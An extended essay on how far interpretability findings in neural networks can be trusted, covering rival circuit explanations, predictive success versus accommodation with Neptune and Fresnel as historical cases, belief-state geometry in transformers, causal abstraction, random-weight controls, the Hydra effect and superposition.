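4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the right answer leads by 5 points in the program and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also get that input right. If it could reduce the lead by 8, there is no guarantee for that input. A false explanation cannot produce a guarantee above the network's true accuracy, because the third step accounts for every difference between the program and the real network.

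Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. An explanation is therefore useful here only if it gives a good guarantee with less work. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so running it once gives the lead for every pair.

The researchers trained 100 networks. Running every input through a network took 2.20 seconds on average and showed an average accuracy of 100 per cent. Using the coset account, they could guarantee only 0 per cent accuracy for every network. Using their own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average, with close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 for the rest. When they inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks did not fit their account. Some, for instance, lacked neurons for certain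 pairs of points. Yet all the networks they examined had the neuron properties that both earlier teams had described.

The failures are also informative. Historians can say only afterwards that Newton's followers had overlooked a possibility. Here, a guarantee of 0 per cent gave the researchers reason to think they were missing something before anyone knew what it was. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a correct explanation can also give a poor guarantee if the mathematics is too conservative, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened to the coset account.

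A good guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one either, because somebody might find another that gives an equally good guarantee just as quickly. But a rival has to meet that standard, and neither of the earlier accounts did.

### What this means for large models

Researchers have studied far fewer rival explanations for large language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, appears to use one base-10 mechanism both for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August, rather than the 12-position clock one might expect for months. The paper also warns against speaking of "the" addition circuit, as if a large model had only one. Zhong and colleagues found several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm running side by side even in tiny networks.

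Proofs of the kind Wu and colleagues used are hard to extend to such models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, so a proof would have to cover them without running them all. But existing explanations cover only a small part of what a language model computes. The unexplained part could change the scores by far more than the right answer's lead, in which case the proof would guarantee nothing.

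In both small-network cases, a serious rival appeared within about a year of the first account. This suggests that a rival could easily have been missed when the first accounts appeared, even though the networks were tiny and the tasks had exact mathematical descriptions. The two cases don't give a reliable rate, since people write about a dispute more readily than about a search that found nothing. If one team explains a circuit in a language model and nobody has tried to explain it differently, any rival would almost certainly have been missed, so the absence of known rivals is almost no reason to believe the explanation. People can still rely on the explanation for purposes where the likely rivals would give the same result, such as deciding which components to examine next.

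Researchers could measure m directly, which physicists cannot do. They could build networks that run a known algorithm, give them to teams that don't know the algorithm, and count how often the teams settle on a wrong explanation without finding the right one.

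## Whether a prediction made in advance settles the matter

Some philosophers think a surprising prediction that proves correct avoids the problem of rival theories no one has thought of, because a false theory would be unlikely to predict the right result, whichever rival is true.

### Does it matter which came first?

A theory predicts a result if scientists devised the theory before observing the result, and accommodates it if they devised the theory afterwards. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, because it could not do so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). In the twentieth century, Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes by their predictions.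 He called a programme progressive if each new version of its theory led to the discovery of some new fact.

Most people's reaction to a scientist who lies about having predicted a result supports Whewell. *State of the field* quotes Gardner's view that such a lie would be close to fabricating data.

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, reply that dates do not appear in the calculation. Evidence E multiplies the odds on a theory T by

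P(E | T) / P(E | not T)

and neither probability depends on when anyone thought of T. The same formula explains why accommodation often deserves little credit. Suppose an experiment has 20 possible outcomes, all equally likely if the theory is false. A rigid theory that allows only the outcome that occurred gives it a probability of 1, so the odds on that theory rise twentyfold. An adjustable theory might contain a number with 20 possible settings, each of which leads to a different outcome. If all the settings are equally likely beforehand, this theory gives every outcome a probability of 1/20, and its odds do not change.

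The result still favours one setting over the other 19. Howson made a similar point against philosophers who hold that a hypothesis gets no support from the data used to build it. If someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, returning each one before the next draw, and 300 are black, the hypothesis that roughly 27 to 33 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black is built from the data and also very well supported by them.

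Patrick Maher thinks it may matter whether a theory came before or after the evidence for it. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, he lists Leibniz, Huygens and Thomas Kuhn among those who gave more weight to evidence predicted in advance. He imagines someone who writes down the results of 100 coin tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. The chance of doing this by guessing is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so this person almost certainly has a reliable method, and their forecast for the last toss deserves trust. If someone instead watches 99 tosses, copies down the results and adds a guess for the last one, there is no reason to trust that guess.

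In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself, and argues that Maher has not shown otherwise. For Worrall, the question is whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory. This fits the coin example, where the early list is impressive because its author could not have copied the results. An early prediction is good evidence that nobody adjusted the theory to fit the fact, but other evidence can show this too.

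### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s the planet Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that there was an unknown planet beyond Uranus and calculated where to look. In September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune on his first night of searching, within one degree of the calculated position.

The discovery of Neptune did not confirm everything Le Verrier had said about the planet. He put its average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, but the true figure is about 30. The orbit he calculated was wrong, but it gave nearly the right direction for the years around 1846.

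Le Verrier then applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and in 1859 he reported that this shift was 38 arcseconds a century faster than the known planets could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the modern figure is 43.) He proposed that one or more bodies closer to the Sun caused the difference. A country doctor reported seeing one cross the Sun's face, and it became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades, but nobody confirmed a sighting.

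In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity instead of a new planet. According to general relativity, the extra movement in each orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, and a and e the size and elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this is 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

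Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than 50 years, so Einstein did not predict it in Whewell's sense. The philosopher Elie Zahar still counted it as a novel success, arguing that Einstein had not used it to construct his theory. Einstein did check his drafts against Mercury, but his formula has nothing he could have adjusted to get 43, so the agreement is strong evidence even though astronomers already knew the number.

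In 1859 Vulcan was about as well supported as Neptune had been before Galle looked. Each proposed planet explained a real anomaly, and Le Verrier was by then famous for predicting Neptune. His reasoning relied on Newton's theory, which was accurate enough for Uranus but slightly wrong close to the Sun. Astronomers had good reason to search for both planets, but they had to look to find out that only Neptune existed. Within weeks of Neptune's discovery, William Lassell found a moon orbiting it, which gave astronomers a way to measure the planet's mass without relying on Uranus's orbit.

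### A true prediction from a false theory

A theory can also make a surprising prediction that comes true and still be wrong about what exists. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a competition at the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Poisson, a judge who favoured the particle theory, worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. Waves from all round the disc's edge travel the same distance to that point, so they arrive in step and reinforce one another. This seemed absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

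Fresnel and most later physicists thought that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic substance filling all of space. The ether does not exist. In 1981 Laudan used cases like this one to attack the no-miracles argument. He argued that many once-successful theories have turned out to be false, so today's successful theories probably will too. Stemeroff (2022) describes this pessimistic induction as one of the strongest arguments against scientific realism.

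Worrall proposed a compromise called structural realism in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he wanted to do justice to both arguments, and pointed to what survived when Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field replaced Fresnel's ether. Fresnel's equations for reflected light are an example. When light hits glass head-on, the fraction reflected is

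((n − 1) / (n + 1))²

where n is the factor by which the glass slows light. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, so about 4 per cent is reflected. Maxwell's theory gives the same formula. A structural realist believes in the relations that the equations describe, but not in the theory's account of what stands in those relations.

A physicist in 1820 could have asked which of the theory's assumptions the successful prediction needed, even without knowing which parts of the theory would survive. Poisson's calculation required waves that reinforce and cancel one another, but it did not depend on what the waves were made of. Arago's spot was therefore good evidence for waves but poor evidence for the ether.

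### Will it keep predicting elsewhere?

Anna Salamon's *Were atoms real?* argues that when chemists in 1860 debated whether atoms were real or only useful, they wanted to know whether atoms would keep giving accurate predictions outside the narrow setting in which chemists already used them. She compares a theory to a map, which comes with conventions about how to read it. People can use a map of North America to predict the distance from New York to Toronto, but they can't infer the color of Canada from the pink on the map. People call a theoretical entity a useful device while it is reliable only under narrow conventions, and real once they can use it freely as part of a wider picture. Physicists came to use atoms this way when atoms, which had been introduced to explain the proportions in which substances combine, also helped to explain the electric charge on oil drops.

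Salamon counts the ether as a failure by this standard because it led physicists to wrongly expect that the Earth's motion would affect the measured speed of light. Neptune passes because it also accounts for the motion of its moon Triton, while Vulcan explained only Mercury's orbit.

The verdict can change, however. The ether did well in new settings for much of the nineteenth century before physicists abandoned it. Van Fraassen could also accept a posit that passed every such test without believing in it. Salamon's proposal is most useful as advice about the next step, which is to take a posit that works in one setting and try it in a different one.

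### A shape derived before anyone looked

Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to make quantitative predictions that experiments could refute. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) provide perhaps the clearest example so far in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They worked out what shape the activations of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, should form if the network had learned to predict the output of a hidden process.

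The main example is a process with three hidden states that prints one letter at each step. It first stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then prints the letter that belongs to the resulting state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, or each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer sees only the letters and has to estimate the state from them.

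Suppose the observer knows these probabilities and has seen a single A, which makes the probability of state 1 equal to 0.85. The process may change state before the next letter, so the probability of state 1 falls to

0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725

and states 2 and 3 have 0.11375 each. If the next letter is B, the observer multiplies each figure by the probability that the state would print a B:

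- State 1: 0.7725 × 0.075 = 0.0579
- State 2: 0.11375 × 0.85 = 0.0967
- State 3: 0.11375 × 0.075 = 0.0085

Dividing each by their total gives the observer's new estimate, called a belief state.

| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

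The three numbers in each row add up to 1, so each row can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Each new letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeating this for every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern made of smaller versions of itself. The process fully determines the fractal, so the researchers have nothing to adjust.

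They trained a small transformer to predict the next letter, without giving it any information about the states. For each sequence they recorded the 64 activations in its final layer, then used linear regression to find the fixed weighted sums of those activations that came closest to the three probabilities. When they plotted the results, they saw the predicted fractal.

The team ran several controls to check whether the regression had imposed the fractal. They fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the sequences and still found the fractal in the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal was missing early in training and appeared gradually, so it did not come from the network's design or its random starting weights.

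These controls do not exclude a simpler explanation, that the network represents only the probabilities of the next letter. For this process,

P(next letter is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × P(state 1)

and the same holds for the other letters and states. A plot of next-letter probabilities would therefore be a shrunken copy of the same fractal.

Shai and colleagues' other process, which repeatedly generates two random bits followed by their XOR, can separate the two explanations. An observer who knows where each group of three starts gives the next bit a 50 per cent chance of being 1 both after a complete group and after the first bit of a group. The observer's belief state differs between these two cases because the bits expected later differ. The distances between the network's representations of different belief states closely matched the distances between the belief states themselves (R² of 0.95,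 where 1 is a perfect match), but not the distances between next-bit probabilities (R² of 0.31).

The team found this second shape only in the activations of all the layers combined, not in any single layer. The theory does not specify where the shape should be, so its location does not count as a successful prediction.

### Which parts of the theory the success supports

An ideal predictor provably must distinguish between any two pasts that lead to different futures. A network that predicts almost perfectly therefore has to carry this information somewhere, so finding it is no surprise. The risky claim was that simple weighted sums of the activations would be enough to read it out. Shai and colleagues point out that a hand-built transformer solves the XOR task perfectly without arranging its activations this way. The fractal is good evidence that ordinary training produces the simpler arrangement,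 at least in small networks.

A successful prediction is not evidence about which process generated the letters, since infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory also does not predict how a network will treat sequences held out of its training.

Nor did the 2024 experiments show how the network computes its estimates. An observer can update them one letter at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism handles all the earlier letters at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in a one-layer network adds a separate correction for each earlier letter. The size of the correction shrinks by a factor of

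1 − 3x

for each step back, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other states. If x is 0.15, letters one, two and three steps back have relative weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. These corrections add up to a different fractal, which nobody had expected, and the next part of the network bends it into the predicted one.

The team developed this explanation after seeing the unexpected fractal, but it also led to a new prediction. If x is above one third, the factor is negative, so the corrections should alternate in sign. A single attention head cannot produce alternating corrections because its weights are never negative, but two heads working in opposite directions can. As predicted, networks with one head performed worse on such processes, and networks with two matched the theory. The match for the intermediate fractal was closest when each state printed its own letter with a probability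 between 0.2 and 0.6, well below the 0.85 in the 2024 experiment.

As with light, the predicted pattern was found, but the most natural explanation of it turned out to be wrong. People can reasonably believe that these small networks represent belief states, but not that they update those states one letter at a time.

A prediction is more informative if a serious rival theory predicts something else. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five hidden processes running at once, each with three dimensions of hidden state. A network that tracked every combination would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need 5 × 2 = 10. Because some dimensions matter much more than others, the team counted how many it took to capture 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. By that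 measure, the predictions were 135 for tracking every combination and 10 for tracking each process separately, and the trained network needed 11. Even when the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, networks began with about 10 dimensions and added more later.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to processes that influence each other, which it calls agents. It proves that any process with two streams of output can be described as two interacting agents, so the fact that such a description fits is not evidence for it. The evidence comes from the trained networks, which tracked each agent in a separate part of their activations.

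### From toy processes to language

All these networks were small and trained on the processes in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) took the kind of step that Salamon recommends. They gave six existing language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to have been seen by the models before. The team could read the belief states from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For most processes, the activations also contained more information about the belief states than next-letter probabilities could supply, and the surplus was roughly as large as the theory predicted. For the three-state process, the theory predicted no surplus, and the team found none.

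This is good evidence that the theory works beyond the networks it was first tested on, but the researchers selected processes that the models could predict well. For most of the process families they examined closely, sequences with only short-range patterns or none also produced surprisingly high R² values, so part of a high R² does not reflect the full process.

The theory does not yet give such precise predictions for ordinary language. A process that generated English would have far more hidden states than a model has dimensions, so the model would have to compress the shape, and nobody can calculate how.

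*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a known hidden process to otherwise ordinary text. Jerpelea had a language model write while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. A new model trained on this text represented the belief states with an R² of 0.49. But a control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the others, scored 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score did not depend on learning the ring.

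Jerpelea also asked whether the new model arranged the eight states in a ring. An obvious ring appeared at first, but it vanished when he used only text from before the first switch, where no earlier state could influence the activations. He then looked for a less prominent ring, and the true order of the states fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control models, the true order did not stand out. This is encouraging, but he reports turning to the second analysis after the ring had disappeared from the first, and being free to try another analysis makes a match less surprising.

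Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for similar shapes in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary text. He found 13 groups of features that seemed to form a triangle or a pyramid. In five of them, a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in at least one of two tests. Only one of the five also did well when he pushed the model's activations towards the corners of the shape, and some randomly assembled groups scored as high on that test as most of the real ones. Unlike Shai and colleagues, Levinson had no theory specifying which shapes the text should produce, so his search could find candidates to pursue but not test a prediction about them.

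## Whether intervening on a posited mechanism shows that it is real

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that using electrons as tools gives physicists a better reason to believe in them than the success of any theory about them. His example was a search for free quarks, particles whose charge is a third or two thirds of an electron's. Physicists at Stanford measured the charge on a small ball of niobium, because a stray quark would leave it with a charge that was not a whole multiple of an electron's. To adjust the charge, they sprayed the ball with electrons or positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

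This view, entity realism, separates believing in a thing from believing a theory about it. Hacking observed that members of a team can hold incompatible accounts of the electron and still build a working electron gun. They only need to agree on a few facts about what electrons do, such as how a magnet bends their path.

Critics reply that people can manipulate something while describing it wrongly. In the 1740s Benjamin Franklin stored electricity in glass jars and released it when he chose. He thought it was a single fluid that flowed from bodies with too much of it, which he called positive, to bodies with too little. His experiments worked even though the moving charges in a metal wire are electrons, which go the other way.

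Hacking could answer that Franklin really was manipulating electric charge, whatever he believed about it. That is a fair defence of the claim that charge is real, but it helps interpretability much less, because the dispute there is over how to describe a network's activations, and Franklin's description of charge was wrong.

### Swapping activations between runs

Interpretability researchers often use steering to check a description. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) discusses a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled "transit infrastructure". When the Anthropic researchers raised it to five times its usual maximum and asked for the best way to a grocery store down the street, the model's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". The new answer fits the label, but it would fit "bridges" just as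 well. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering in an open model, Llama 3.1, but found that the effect depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and that features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

Causal abstraction is a stricter test. Researchers write down an algorithm, match each of its variables to some part of the network, and predict what will happen when they replace that part's activations with those from another run. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network receives two pairs of items and has to determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The proposed algorithm first checks whether the items in each pair are equal, then compares the two results.

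| Run | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 5, 5, 2, 7 | yes | no | no |
| Input 4, 9, 3, 3 | no | yes | no |
| First input, with the left result taken from the second | no | no | yes |

Researchers run the second input, copy the activations that supposedly hold the left result, and paste them into the run on the first input. Both inputs give "no" on their own, but the algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap. If the network now answers "yes", the swap has come out as predicted. The share of swaps that do so is the interchange intervention accuracy. A rival algorithm that checks only the left pair as a separate step also predicts "yes" here, so the researchers have to swap the right result too.

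The two results may not be stored in separate neurons. Let L and R be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and suppose one neuron holds L + R and another holds L − R. The first input then gives activations of 1 and 1, and the second gives 1 and −1. Copying the first neuron's activation would change nothing, and copying the second's would change both L and R. To swap L alone, researchers have to calculate L and R from the activations (half their sum and half their difference), replace L, and convert back, which gives activations of 0 and 0. Sutter and colleagues call the conversion rule an alignment map. Researchers don't know the map beforehand, so they usually train one on example swaps until the network gives the answers the algorithm predicts.

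### When the map does the work

In the example with L and R, the map is linear, meaning that it uses only fixed weighted sums, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. Two of these assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart, and that every possible output can be produced by some setting of each layer. Roughly speaking, whether or not the network used the algorithm, someone who knew the whole network could get a perfect match by building a map that looks up which inputs the activations came from, works out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and picks activations that lead to that answer.

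The proof doesn't cover networks with random weights, since they can't perform the task, but the team's experiments do. On the task with two pairs, the most complicated maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy in an untrained network, where chance would give 50. The team also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, untrained models of every size passed 100 per cent of the swaps. Two of the trained models, with 31 million and 70 million weights, never learned to complete such sentences, but the team could still align the algorithm with them.

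These maps also worked on new sentences, so they had not simply memorised their training examples. But their accuracy was low when the sentences contained names they had not been trained on. An electron gun can charge things other than niobium, whereas a map that works only for familiar names gives much weaker grounds for thinking that the network keeps track of the order of names in general.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

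Other methods also find structure in random networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, an early language model, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this from the activations better than chance. Although the network had learned nothing about sentiment, "awful" and "wonderful" still produced different activations, and the probe could learn from its examples which activations went with positive reviews and which with negative ones.

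Heap and colleagues looked for the same problem in sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each autoencoder, they picked 100 features at random and had another language model describe each one from texts that activated it. They scored each description by how well it helped that model recognise which words activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random weights. The scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers replaced each word's input with new random numbers every time the word occurred, which shows that the test can give a bad score.

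One feature in a random network responded to the "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A word enters the network as the same numbers each time, and random layers preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to pick up. The feature therefore tracks something that did not come from training. Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random models by measuring how many different words activate a feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of those features still matched their descriptions. In the random models, most features responded to only one word or a few.

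Interventions can fail to expose features that an autoencoder hasn't really learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones, using trained language models. In one version they fixed every feature's direction at random. In another they let training move each direction only a limited distance from a random start, and in a third they fixed at random which inputs would activate each feature. On a test of whether changing features makes precise edits to the model's output, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. On the quality of the features' descriptions, they scored 0.87 and 0.90 respectively.

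The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds, because training can still supply up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length. Even so, it is striking that the editing test did not distinguish the two kinds. In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all common.

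A finding is weak evidence for a claim if random networks produce it nearly as often, and a likelihood ratio shows how weak. Suppose someone gives a 30 per cent chance to the claim that a network has learned a certain feature, and that the test would succeed 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true. If we use the success rate in random networks as the success rate when the claim is false, a success multiplies the odds on the claim by 90 per cent divided by the random-network rate.

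| Success rate in random networks | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.06 | 31% |
| 45% | 2 | 46% |
| 5% | 18 | 89% |

In the top row, ten straight successes would raise the probability to only 43 per cent, even if they were independent. If random networks always pass, as they did in the swaps with names, success does not raise the probability at all. These numbers are invented, and the real ratios may be lower. A trained network that lacks the claimed feature can still pass because of something else it has learned, so the success rate when the claim is false may be higher than random networks suggest.

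### More than one working circuit

A trained network can also have several rival explanations that all pass. This happened with the XOR networks described earlier, where the swap test was one of the tests the explanations passed. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are 16 ways to pair a run with a second run to copy from, and each swap has a yes-or-no result. A wrong explanation can pass 16 such tests much more easily than thousands. In one network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them passed every swap. The step "at least one input is 1" passed in either of two neurons, so even someone who knew the right formula could not have said where the network carried it out.

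Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks in their comparison of sizes had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The team also trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only the last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that worked. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

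Redundancy partly explains these numbers. If two pathways can each produce the right answer, a circuit that contains either one alone will pass. Redundancy also leads to the opposite mistake, in which researchers dismiss an important component because removing it changes little. If an engineer cuts a hospital's mains supply and the lights stay on, the mains may still have been powering them until the backup generator started.

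McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. For each layer, they measured how much it added directly to the score of the model's preferred answer, and how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer may also disrupt later ones.

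The researchers looked at what the other layers did after an ablation. In the examples they show, a later attention layer added much more to the answer's score than before, and some of the layers that normally lower the score lowered it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early layer adds 5 to the score, a later one adds 1 and a third subtracts 2, for a total of 4. Without the early layer, the later one adds 3 and the third subtracts only 1, for a total of 2. The score falls by only 2, although the early layer was adding 5.

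McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed part of a network, other parts partly made up for the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. This happened even though the network had not been trained with parts switched off at random, which would encourage it to develop backups. Little change after removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the component doesn't matter. Researchers can get better evidence by also measuring what the component contributes when the network is intact, or by removing the suspected backup at the same time.

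### Comparing with random networks

The simplest remedy for false findings is a random-weight control that uses many random copies of the network. If r out of B copies match or beat the trained network, the estimated probability of getting such a good result from random weights is

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

In the dead salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues applied this test to a trained BERT model, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 20 random copies of the model. In every layer, a probe for sentiment did far better than guessing but was not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, passed the test only in the middle layers.

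The test shows that the original probe results were poor evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment, but not that BERT had learned nothing about it. With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. If even one random copy does as well as the trained network, p is 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is not significant. The gap between trained and random BERT also widened in the later layers. More random copies would give a clearer answer.

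Méloux and colleagues themselves call this a very low bar. A method that passes has found something that the trained network has and random networks lack. But the researcher's description of it may still be wrong, and the comparison doesn't help researchers choose between two algorithms that both fit the trained network.

### Limiting the maps

The obvious way to fix causal abstraction is to forbid complicated maps. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, linear maps worked much better as a test. The model with 410 million weights began to master the sentences with names after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. The most complicated map was nearly perfect even before training began.

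But this remedy assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks sometimes don't, in which case a linear map could miss a real variable. They see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Even the linear maps sometimes succeeded on more swaps than the model's accuracy would suggest, so the maps themselves may have done some of the computation.

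Testing maps on new kinds of input avoids part of this difficulty, because researchers don't have to decide in advance which maps are too complicated. The map that failed on unfamiliar names would have failed this test whatever its form. Researchers could also train equally complicated maps on random copies of the network and count only the difference in accuracy.

### Saying what an intervention supports

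Some false claims overstate the results of good experiments. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state which quantity they want to know, which interventions would reveal it, and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. A probe may predict refusals using information that the model itself does not use. If changing the model's activations changes how often it refuses, those activations affect refusal on the kinds of prompt tested. This doesn't show that researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the change will work against new ways of tricking the model.

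To extend the claim to new conditions, researchers need reasons to think that the relevant causes work the same way there. They also need data in which the properties they want to distinguish vary independently. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, no method can learn from those examples which of the two a direction represents. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them.

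Most experiments that Franklin's successors had done with electric currents would have come out the same whether the moving charges were positive or negative. But in 1879, Edwin Hall passed a current through a strip of gold leaf between the poles of an electromagnet. The magnetic field pushes the moving charges to one side of the strip, and the sign of the resulting voltage depends on whether they are positive or negative.

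A similar test could help with a direction that is said to represent refusal but might instead represent the harmfulness of the request. Researchers could tell a model to decline all questions about cooking, ask it for a soup recipe, and then lower its activations along that direction. The model should start to answer if the direction represents refusal and keep declining if it represents harmfulness. Until someone runs such a test, people can rely on the direction to change how often the model refuses prompts like those already tried, but they have little reason to believe one description over the other.

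## Whether different methods find the same features

The results of an intervention often fit several descriptions of a network, but agreement between methods might rule some of them out. Poincaré accepted atoms because entirely different experiments gave matching numbers. Interpretability researchers can similarly check whether two methods, or two runs of one method, find the same features in a network.

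### From superposition to autoencoders

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) begins by noting that it would be convenient if every neuron stood for one recognisable thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons seemed to, but such neurons looked rare in large language models. The team proposed superposition to explain why, and studied it in small networks trained on artificial data, where they could choose the features and how often each occurred.

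Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. The two activations are the coordinates of a point, and each concept has a direction from the centre, with the directions spaced 72° apart. When one concept is active at strength 1, its own direction scores 1, the two neighbouring directions score 0.31 and the other two score −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every score and replaces negative results with zero, only the active concept still has a score above zero.

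The arrangement fails when two concepts that are not neighbours are active together. Their own directions then score 0.19 each, while the direction between them scores 0.62, so an absent concept registers as present. If each concept is active on half of all inputs, two or more are active together on 81 per cent of inputs, and the arrangement is useless. If each is active on one input in a hundred, two or more are active together on about one input in a thousand. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition lets small networks store extra features when those features are rare, though with some interference.

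The toy networks showed that superposition was possible, but not that language models use it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that their best test of the toy models was whether the models' predictions matched what researchers had seen of neurons with several unrelated meanings. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways such neurons could arise. For example, a network may have no more features than neurons but store them along directions that mix neurons. In an earlier example, two neurons held L + R and L − R, so each responded to both variables, although two neurons are enough for two variables.

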